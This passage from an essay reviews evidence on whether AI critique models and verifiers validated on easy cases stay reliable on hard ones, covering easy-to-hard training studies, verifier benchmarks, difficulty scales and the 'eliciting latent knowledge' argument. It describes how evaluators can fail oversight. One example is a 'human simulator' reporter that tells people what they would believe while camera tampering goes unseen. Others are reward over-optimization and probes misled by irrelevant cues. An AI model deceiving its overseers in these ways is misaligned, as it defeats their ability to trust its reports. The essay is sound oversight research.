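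Sun and colleagues trained some evaluators to predict whether a whole solution was correct, some to judge each step, and some to do both. The step labels came from PRM800K, a dataset of human labels, or from an automatic method. The evaluators and the models that wrote the solutions were 7-billion- or 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2.

In the first test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem and the evaluator helped choose among their final answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. Weighted voting instead counts each solution in proportion to the evaluator's score. Suppose 40 solutions give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.5, and 30 give the answer 15, with an average score of 0.8. The majority vote picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, because the scores for 15 total 24 and the scores for 12 total 20.

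Weighted voting consistently beat the majority vote, and by a wider margin on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the best 34-billion-parameter system answered 52.5% of a 500-problem test set correctly. The best majority-vote result the paper reports for an easy-trained generator of that size was 46.0%, with 256 solutions per problem. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator could also improve the selection among a 34-billion-parameter generator's solutions, which is encouraging for overseeing stronger models with weaker ones.

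Choosing the solution with the highest score worked less well than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect over-optimization, meaning that a search for the highest score starts to find solutions that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes. If so, the evaluator's scores were accurate enough to be useful as weights in a vote, but not accurate enough to rely on for picking a single solution.

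They then used the evaluators to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model, using step labels from people. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| How the generator learned | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarded for correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
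| Then PPO on all problems, rewarded for correct answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| Then PPO on all problems, rewarded by the easy-trained evaluator and for correct answers to easy problems | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here for the hopeful view. An evaluator trained only on easy problems provided a more useful reward on hard problems than checking against the actual answers did. One likely reason is that the evaluator judges every step, while an answer check judges only the final answer.

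But the gains on hard problems were small. Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 262 hard problems, so the increase from 12.2% to 14.9% means the model solved seven more. Only two of those seven depended on the evaluator, since PPO on easy problems without it had already reached 14.1%. With the automatic step labels, the best overall score was 34.0%, above the previous record of 33.0% for a model trained on every level. But another algorithm, iterative DPO, reached the same score using only easy problems. When Sun and colleagues also gave it the evaluator's scores on hard problems, its accuracy on those problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%.

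They found a similar pattern in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose one of sixteen programs for each interview-level problem. When the larger model wrote the programs, 10.7% of the evaluator's choices passed every test, compared with about 5% for random choices and 18.3% for a perfect evaluator. The evaluator therefore did better than random choice but missed many working programs. On 100 competition problems, it chose a working program for 3, although at least one existed for 8.

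Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. Their main evidence is that weighted voting helps more on harder problems. This is suggestive, but majority voting leaves more room for improvement on those problems, so an evaluator could help more there while judging less accurately. The generators didn't generalize badly either. A small generator that imitated solutions only to easy problems solved 12.2% of the hard ones, compared with 9.9% for one that imitated solutions at every level. A spot-check also tests individual verdicts, but the main results report how much the evaluators improved the final answers, not how often they judged a step correctly.

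There is a theoretical reason to expect evaluators to have an advantage. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without being able to produce correct answers efficiently. One of its test tasks involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. The proof doesn't show that an evaluator that has learned to judge routes through small networks will correctly judge routes through large ones.

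### Later verifiers on harder problems

Both 2024 studies tested models that are now old, and later work on such evaluators, which researchers often call verifiers, has had more mixed results. Most of the later studies train verifiers on school and competition problems and test them on olympiad problems or in other subjects, instead of repeating the strict split between levels 1–3 and 4–5.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a test from 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which experts had marked the first error, if there was one. The existing step-by-step verifiers typically failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. One that the researchers trained themselves on the human labels in PRM800K, which cover MATH problems, did better than the others. A follow-up from early 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), reports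 these results for a verifier with the same kind of training:

| Source of the problems | Correct solutions accepted | First error correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.3% | 53.1% |
| MATH (competitions) | 90.1% | 48.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 86.1% | 29.8% |

The verifier's training transferred unevenly to harder problems. It accepted correct olympiad solutions almost as often as correct MATH solutions, but its success at locating errors fell by more than a third between MATH and Omni-MATH. An auditor who checked mostly correct outputs would miss most of that decline.

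The strongest later support comes from Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning before it judges each step. They started from models that could already reason at length and trained them on only 1,000 examples of checking, covering about 8,000 steps of MATH problems. They compared it with a conventional verifier that had the same base model and was trained on all of the roughly 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, but gave scores without reasoning. When the verifiers chose among candidate solutions, ThinkPRM's choices gave 8% higher accuracy on doctoral-level physics questions and 4.5% higher on programming problems. Neither verifier was trained on physics or code. In mathematics, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on the harder problems.

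A thousand examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the result fits the idea that labels draw out abilities a model already has. Before this training, the same models often failed as verifiers for mundane reasons, such as repeating themselves until they ran out of space or solving the problem again instead of checking the solution. The examples largely fixed this, and the smallest model gained over 70 points on a 100-point scale. But the training problems were not all easy, and the study measured success mainly by comparison with other verifiers, so ThinkPRM could be the best of them on hard problems and still make many mistakes.

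Difficulty is only one thing that can change between training and use. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes harder questions from unfamiliar steps, which appear when a different model writes the solutions. Unfamiliar solutions alone may make a reward model less accurate. *AceMath* (2024) reports that many reward models scored above 95% on one test but only 20% to 37% on another. Both tests draw on MATH problems, so harder questions are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

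*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two changes. It has 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians marked every step. A specialized verifier with a leading score of 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task here. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did far better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. The comparison with ProcessBench doesn't isolate difficulty, because the solutions also came from stronger models and the marking was stricter. Still, a verifier's good score on an earlier, easier test was a poor guide to its score on this one.

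### From training results to an audit

Even if training on easy labels often produces evaluators that are useful on hard problems, a good spot-check may not show that a particular critique tool is one of them. That depends on how often a bad tool would also pass.

Suppose 70% of critique tools look for real bugs and the rest follow some misleading shortcut. Suppose also that the good tools pass a spot-check 95% of the time. If the bad ones pass only 10% of the time, a tool that passes has a 96% chance of being good. If the bad ones pass 80% of the time, the chance is only 73%, barely above the original 70%. The training studies may justify a starting figure above 70%, but they don't measure how often bad tools pass.

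Some shortcuts give the right verdict on almost every easy case. One is to accept any mathematical solution that ends with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, so a verifier using this shortcut would judge more than 96% of them correctly. In Omni-MATH, 51.8% of such solutions had a faulty step, so the same verifier would be wrong more often than right. A sample of 200 of these GSM8K solutions would contain about seven that could reveal the problem. The argument that easy cases will expose a wrong concept depends on having enough such solutions, and a random sample may contain too few.

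A model can also have the right concept but be unable to apply it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 general models as verifiers of answers in mathematics, science and logic. As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were checking, so when their own answer to a hard problem was wrong, they rejected correct answers from other models. Such errors appeared in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems. Similarly, the accountant in the earlier comparison may know what an error is and still lose track of a complicated tax scheme.

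Even weak verifiers reliably recognized correct answers to easy problems, so those answers do little to help an auditor choose between tools. The verifiers' ability to catch wrong answers depended less on the difficulty of the problem than on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose errors were more consistent and harder to spot. For a spot-check to be informative about hard cases, the easy outputs, such as short changes, should at least come from the same model as the hard ones rather than from last year's model.

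These studies all test models on their own, but an assisted verdict also depends on a person, who can correct the AI on easy cases. Suppose a critique model is wrong on 10% of short changes and raters catch nine in ten of its errors. The assisted verdicts are then wrong on 1% of short changes. Now suppose the model generalizes perfectly and is also wrong on 10% of long changes, but raters catch only one in ten of those errors. The assisted verdicts are then wrong on 9% of long changes, nine times the rate for short ones, even though the model is just as accurate.

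The assumption that people catch fewer errors on hard cases is realistic even for experts. Judging a solution may be easier than solving the problem, but it also gets harder as the problems do. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in written solutions. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers had to give them reference solutions. Even with those, the first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the faulty solutions to the easier GSM8K problems and 48% of those to the harder Omni-MATH problems.

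People also bring opinions about the AI to the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats a judge's beliefs about the system being evaluated as a possible source of bias in scalable oversight, where AI helps people supervise AI. A rater who has found a critique model reliable on a hundred short changes may accept its critique of a long one when unsure. The evaluators in Sun's experiments had no such history with the models they scored, and their own weights did not change between problems.

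It is also hard to confirm the generalization by other means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests that scalable oversight could help determine whether an agent has generalized from its training tasks to research tasks with no clear right answer. It adds that nobody knows whether the existing proposals work on research tasks of this kind. If developers trust assisted verdicts on hard cases because they expect the critique model to generalize, they can't use those verdicts to prove that it has.

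An auditor can at least measure how much of the accuracy comes from the AI by having an expert score the critiques on their own, on the same easy cases, before the raters see them. If the critiques are right on 90% of cases and the assisted verdicts on 99%, the raters supplied the difference. The experiments with trained evaluators give some reason to expect the 90% accuracy, but not the 99%, to hold on harder cases.

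## The case that the evidence fades as cases get harder

People with the more cautious view accept that a critique model's skill carries over to harder cases, but they expect less of it to carry over as the cases get harder. They would treat good agreement on ten-line changes as decent evidence about thirty-line changes, weak evidence about three-hundred-line changes and almost no evidence about two-thousand-line changes.

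People who think the evidence fades as cases get harder give two reasons. First, training on easy questions seems to help most with questions that are only slightly harder. Second, an auditor picks cases that are easy for people, which may not be easy for the AI, so she may misjudge how much harder the hard cases are for the AI than those in her sample.

### Measuring difficulty from models' answers

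To test whether skill fades with distance, researchers need a scale of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues built one from language models' answers rather than from school grades or expert ratings. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, for six datasets: ARC, GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions about the clues). Each dataset had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models.

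They turned these answers into difficulty scores with item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each question *i* a difficulty β*ᵢ* and each test-taker *j*, here a language model, an ability θ*ⱼ*. The probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

The model's chance of being right depends only on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units higher, 95%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

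More elaborate versions allow for lucky guesses, or for questions that separate strong models from weak ones especially well. Kordi and colleagues tried several, but one placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale. The simple version, the Rasch model, ranked questions almost the same way with a random quarter of the models as with all of them. When every model answers every question, its ranking matches a plain count of correct answers, so the ranking depends little on the theory.

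The Rasch formula can also show why evidence might fade even if the hopeful view is largely right. Suppose the formula describes a critique model perfectly, so that one number, its ability, determines its accuracy on both easy and hard cases, and the hard cases are four units harder. A critique model that is right on 97% of easy cases would then be right on 37% of hard ones, while one that is right on 99% of easy cases would be right on 64% of hard ones. An auditor with 300 easy cases can't reliably tell 97% from 99%. Because small differences in accuracy on easy cases become large ones on hard cases, the auditor's prediction gets less precise as the cases get harder.

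### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset from easiest to hardest and divided them into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned (further trained) seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning.

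The gains were largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, the largest Qwen model did well on other easy questions, but its accuracy fell quickly in the harder half of the dataset. When the training and test bins were far enough apart, accuracy dropped below its level before fine-tuning. Models trained on the hardest BBH questions likewise got worse at the easy ones.

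The pattern varied by dataset and model. On ARC, fine-tuning made almost no difference to any other bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models carried over a moderate amount of what they had learned, but the Llama models mostly did not.

These results seem to contradict the earlier studies by Hase, Sun and their colleagues, which found that training on easy data helped a lot with hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies tested smaller jumps in difficulty than they appeared to. Those studies sorted questions into two or three broad levels of difficulty, based mostly on human measures, and a "hard" question might be no harder for a model than an "easy" one. Hase's team had also found that the benefit of easy labels shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, so the disagreement is partly about how far apart "easy" and "hard" are.

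An older experiment, which measured difficulty by how people performed, found a similar decline. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models to predict the first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle had an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve it. The researchers trained the models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. Training on easy puzzles improved the average result and often helped with puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, though, the models did about as well as before training or slightly worse. The ratings were an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because they covered the whole sequence of moves and the models had to find only the first. On language tasks, the researchers found that large models often did well after training only on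 easy examples.

### Whether the test is too harsh

A supporter of the hopeful view can reply that fine-tuning on one narrow bin is a harsh test of transfer. A bin of ARC questions has only 117 examples, and the models went through their training bin five times. A model might adapt to the quirks of those questions and lose some of its general ability. A drop below the starting accuracy would then be a result of the fine-tuning, not evidence that the original model lacked the right concepts.

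The same experiment provides some evidence for this. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned models on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they had to replace many of the solutions with correct ones written by a Qwen or Llama model. They also acknowledge that training on one bin at a time leaves out mixtures of difficulty, which are closer to how developers train models.

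The training method may matter too. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained models on planning problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to prepare a dish when some steps can happen at once. They wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code. With reinforcement learning, a small model trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78% of the ordinary-language problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone. With supervised fine-tuning on answers, starting with graphs made almost no difference. The study tested transfer between formats, not levels of difficulty, but Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so they may have underestimated how much a model could carry over.

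The main finding of Lin and colleagues gives less support to the hopeful view. Training on graphs or code alone didn't reliably help with the versions in ordinary language, even though the same procedure solves all three. So difficulty is not the only difference between cases that matters. A two-thousand-line code change is harder to review than a ten-line one, but it also contains different things, such as interactions between files, which a critique model might handle badly for reasons unrelated to length.

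The reply weakens the case that training on easy examples does harm, but there is still reason for caution because the gains also shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. How much they would shrink in a current critique model is unknown. Kordi and colleagues saw similar patterns in all the model sizes they tested, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Developers in 2026 can use much more capable models to write critiques, and they don't fine-tune them on a single narrow band of difficulty first.

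### Easy for people and easy for the AI

The other argument for the cautious view holds even if the training results are too pessimistic. If different things are difficult for people and models, an auditor who moves from cases that are easy for people to cases that are hard for people doesn't know how much harder they have become for the AI.

Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based scores with human measures of difficulty using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two measures put questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These were some of the results:

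| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The first two correlations were the highest, and most of the others were close to zero. The same measure could also correlate with difficulty in opposite directions on different datasets. Longer answers went with harder questions in MATH but with easier ones in MMLU-Pro. The MATH correlations may be too low because that dataset included only the hardest level of problems, and correlations tend to be weaker when questions are similar in difficulty.

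One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest bin for models, and two models with around 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was in the easiest bin.

Question length and school grade are only rough guides to what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real students' results instead. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They gave the same questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used the Rasch formula to estimate how hard each question was for the models. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models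 was 0.13 on the medical questions and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the others.

The mismatch was almost entirely in one direction. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. But among the easiest third, the share of questions that most models failed was zero in the medical and SAT reading sets, 0.4% in the Cambridge set and 1.3% in SAT mathematics. A third-grade question that large models get wrong seems to be an exception, at least on standard exams.

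If cases that are hard for people are often easy for the AI, its help may be just as good on long code changes as on short ones. The verdicts on hard cases might therefore be fine, but on the cautious view there is a limit to how much an auditor can learn about them from easy cases. If the AI is almost never wrong on the easy cases, the auditor learns little about what raters do when its help is bad.

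### Errors on easy cases

Other researchers have found more errors on easy questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it.

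Difficulty for people predicted the models' errors much better than it did in Kordi's study. Part of the difference is probably that the additions ranged from one digit to a hundred, while school arithmetic problems are all fairly similar in difficulty. Even so, the models made mistakes on very easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

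Zhou's team also asked people to judge, without AI help, whether the models' answers were correct. The participants could recognize which questions were hard, but they often accepted wrong answers and didn't reject answers more often as the questions got harder. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check, were the only tasks on which the models made few errors and people accepted few wrong answers. An auditor should therefore choose cases that are easy to judge, which may not be the ones that are easy to answer. Most participants were not experts, so a trained code reviewer would probably do better on code.

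The newest models in that study came out in 2023, and none of them used the long written reasoning that later became common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) looked for simple mistakes in the leading models of January 2025. By then, models scored around 95% on tests such as GSM8K, and many people blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow's team checked parts of fifteen tests, corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed badly written questions. For most of the tests, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors.

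Real mistakes remained. Most of the models failed a question that describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", then asks what "it" refers to. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A random sample of easy cases could miss a weakness like this unless it happened to include several questions of that type.

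(Like a spot-check that investigates only disagreements, this method misses shared errors, because the team looked at a question only if at least one model's answer differed from the official one.)

By 2026, how AI compares with people depends heavily on the kind of task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes people's lead on tasks that are simple for them as shrinking with each benchmark. For example, when GAIA, a test of questions that are conceptually simple for people, came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

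People still far outperform AI models on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 tasks that require looking back at an image repeatedly, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%. The test has only 85 items, and the researchers built it around a suspected weakness, so it doesn't show how often models fail on everyday images.

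Small changes to a text can also make models less accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and by the most on problems that the models themselves rated as easy. The models also tended to rate a problem as easier with the passage than without it. These problems are hard for most people, so the results aren't evidence about easy cases in an audit, but they suggest that a model's own rating is a poor way to find cases where its help is safe.

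The kind of work therefore matters as much as the difficulty in a spot-check. If raters use an AI critic to judge diagrams or web page layouts, the AI may make many errors even on cases that people can judge quickly, which would let the audit show whether raters resist them. With short pieces of code or text, AI errors on easy cases may be too rare for a few hundred cases to reveal much.

### Measuring agreement at several levels

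People who take the cautious view recommend measuring agreement at several levels of difficulty, not just on the easiest cases, and checking how quickly it falls. For code, level 1 might be changes of up to ten lines, level 2 up to thirty, and so on until people can no longer judge reliably without assistance. Steady agreement across the levels is more reassuring than high agreement on the easiest level alone, and a steep fall is a warning about the cases too hard for people to judge unassisted.

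Suppose the agreement rates at levels 1 to 4 are 98%, 95%, 90% and 82%, and the auditor wants to know what to expect at level 6. She has to choose a curve to extend. The table shows a straight line, a logistic curve (the S-shape of the Rasch formula) that can fall to 0%, and a logistic curve that levels off at 50%:

| Level | Measured | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve with a 50% floor |
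|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | not measured | 78% | 66% | 71% |
| 6 | not measured | 73% | 47% | 62% |

All three curves stay within about 1.5 points of the measurements. With 300 cases at each level, sampling error alone is about one to two points, so the data aren't precise enough to tell which curve is right. But the curves' predictions for level 6 range from 47% to 73%.

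The 50% floor makes sense if about half the outputs are acceptable, because two people guessing at random would still agree half the time. Agreement could fall below that if misleading help pushed assisted raters toward the wrong verdict, so the lower curve is possible. All three curves assume that the levels are evenly spaced. If the step from level 4 to level 6 is as large as the step from level 1 to level 4, even the straight line's prediction is too high.

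A fall in agreement also doesn't show whose judgment is getting worse. In the example, the assisted raters might be right 98% of the time at every level, while the unassisted raters' accuracy falls from 100% at level 1 to 83% at level 4. If the two groups' errors are independent, these accuracies produce exactly the agreement rates in the table. Swapping the accuracies between the groups would produce the same rates. An auditor who blames the AI help for the whole decline might discard the better set of verdicts.

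A second group of unassisted raters can help distinguish between these explanations. If unassisted raters are right 83% of the time at level 4 and make independent mistakes, two of them will agree on only about 72% of cases. If they are right 98% of the time, they will agree on about 96%. At each level, the auditor can compare how often unassisted raters agree with one another and how often they agree with the assisted raters. Once unassisted raters disagree with one another as much as with the assisted raters, the auditor can no longer learn much about the AI assistance from the falling agreement. People may also share mistakes on harder cases, so an expert should still review some of the matching verdicts.

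The auditor also has to decide how to sort the cases by difficulty. Models' difficulty ratings are easy to get but a poor guide. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.28 between models' ratings and students' results, and the ratings were barely better than chance at predicting which questions the models themselves would get wrong. How long unassisted raters take, or how often they disagree, is a better guide to difficulty for people. To measure difficulty for the AI, the auditor can run several critique models on cases with settled answers and count how many get each case wrong.

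Using both scales can reveal a problem that one would miss. Suppose agreement stays near 97% as the changes get longer, but falls to 80% on the cases that most critique models get wrong, whatever their length. An auditor who sorted cases only by length would see no drop in agreement and expect good verdicts on long changes. But the quality of those verdicts would depend on how many of the long changes are hard for the AI.

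Even a trend that is flat on both scales can end suddenly. For example, a critique tool might be able to process only a thousand lines of code at once and ignore the rest. Its critiques could be equally good for changes of 10, 30, 100 and 300 lines, and then miss every bug in the second half of a 2,000-line change, which no curve fitted to the first four results would predict.

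## The case that easy cases cannot tell a truthful evaluator from an imitator

If a critique tool ignores everything after the first thousand lines, its developers could find the defect by giving it a long file with a known bug near the end. The sceptical view concerns a defect that is harder to find. Two evaluators can give the same verdict on every case that people can judge alone and different verdicts on the rest. The auditor can't tell from the easy cases which of the two she has, however many she checks.

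One hypothetical critique model, the truthful evaluator, reports what it has worked out about the code. Another, the imitator, predicts what a competent person would conclude without AI help and reports that. Both are very good at what they do, and in this example the raters simply follow their advice.

| Code change | Can people judge it alone? | Correct verdict | Truthful evaluator | Imitator |
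|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines that crash on an empty list | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 8 lines that fix a spelling mistake | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12 lines that delete a password check | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 2,000 tidy lines with no faults | No | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2,000 tidy lines with a missing permission check | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 2,000 lines that work but look strange | No | Accept | Accept | Reject |

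Both models are right about all three short changes. On the long changes, the truthful evaluator is right three times and the imitator once. Adding thousands more short changes wouldn't help tell them apart, because the imitator gives the verdict a competent person would give, and on easy cases that verdict is correct.

The imitator poses a different problem from the one raised on the cautious view, which was that a model's skill fades as cases get harder. It predicts people's conclusions about long changes as well as those about short ones, but people's conclusions about long changes are less accurate. Measuring agreement at several levels of difficulty could then mislead the auditor. If people tend to make the same mistakes on longer changes, the imitator will keep agreeing with them while the truthful evaluator's agreement rate falls.

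### The two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the best-known version of this argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies the theory of AI safety. Their term "latent knowledge" means information that a model uses to make its predictions but doesn't report.

Their example is an AI that operates a building designed to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. Many plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera in a way that leaves the video looking fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering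 somewhere in its calculations.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it only on simple plans, where they are sure what happened, because they would often give it wrong answers about plans they don't understand. They hope that it will also answer honestly about complicated plans.

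Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. In their simplified test case, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts the values in the predictor's network into concepts people use. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that place is inside the building. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

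The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers about simple plans, so they have the same training error, and the labels provide no reason to prefer either one. When a plan tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. A spot-check doesn't help, because it uses the same kind of case and the same kind of human verdict as training.

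Human mistakes can make an imitator score higher than a truthful evaluator. Suppose unassisted raters are wrong about 3% of easy cases, always in predictable ways. A perfect imitator agrees with them 100% of the time and a perfect truthful evaluator 97%. Training on those verdicts favours the imitator, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and so would an auditor who chose the critique tool with the highest agreement rate. Expert review of the disagreements prevents this on easy cases, because the expert would find that the truthful evaluator was right every time.

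Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a person operates the building, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these labels wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. It would still miss tampering that relies on facts no person understands.

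Another option, closer to AI-assisted evaluation, is to give people AI assistants that help them understand more. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest. The labels then cover harder cases, but a reporter can match them by simulating a person who has this help, and it will be wrong wherever even that person would be fooled. There may always be such cases, because training can find patterns that predict well using far fewer resources than it would take to explain them to people. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, might be far easier to train than a model that could explain why a protein takes its shape.

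Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe a possible situation, however unlikely, where it fails. By that standard, their argument shows that agreement on easy cases can't guarantee a truthful evaluator, but it doesn't show how often training produces an imitator. They say it seems plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

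The argument is also limited to cases where the model has found the right answer. If a critique model hasn't detected that a permission check is missing, it won't report the problem even if it is a truthful evaluator.

### When something stands out more than truth

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether real methods pick up the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this for easy-to-hard training and for unsupervised methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised methods use no correct labels and instead look for a consistent pattern in how the model treats true and false statements.

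Most of the methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. One of the unsupervised methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its negation get opposite scores. Canavan and colleagues also tested combinations of the two approaches, groups of up to 256 probes, and a prompting method that reuses the model's own earlier answers as examples. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, without chatbot training, and they gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning.

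In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school arithmetic problem. The researchers then added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense does, so the methods are more likely to detect it instead of truth.

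This resembles the problem of the two reporters because the misleading feature is somebody's opinion about the answer. The statements about number sizes don't mention a professor, so a probe could judge all of them correctly without revealing the weakness. In code review, the misleading feature might be a note that a senior engineer has already approved the change.

Another test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning label better than the accuracy label, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except one type of probe group. Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the prompt asked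 which comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods identified toxic comments at least about as well as explicit ones.

The last of the three challenges was to recognize questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with claims about what political policy ought to be. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the arithmetic, which is 50% if the two sets of scores vary equally and approaches 100% if only the arithmetic scores vary. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. An auditor who samples only cases with clear answers would never see this overconfidence about the political claims.

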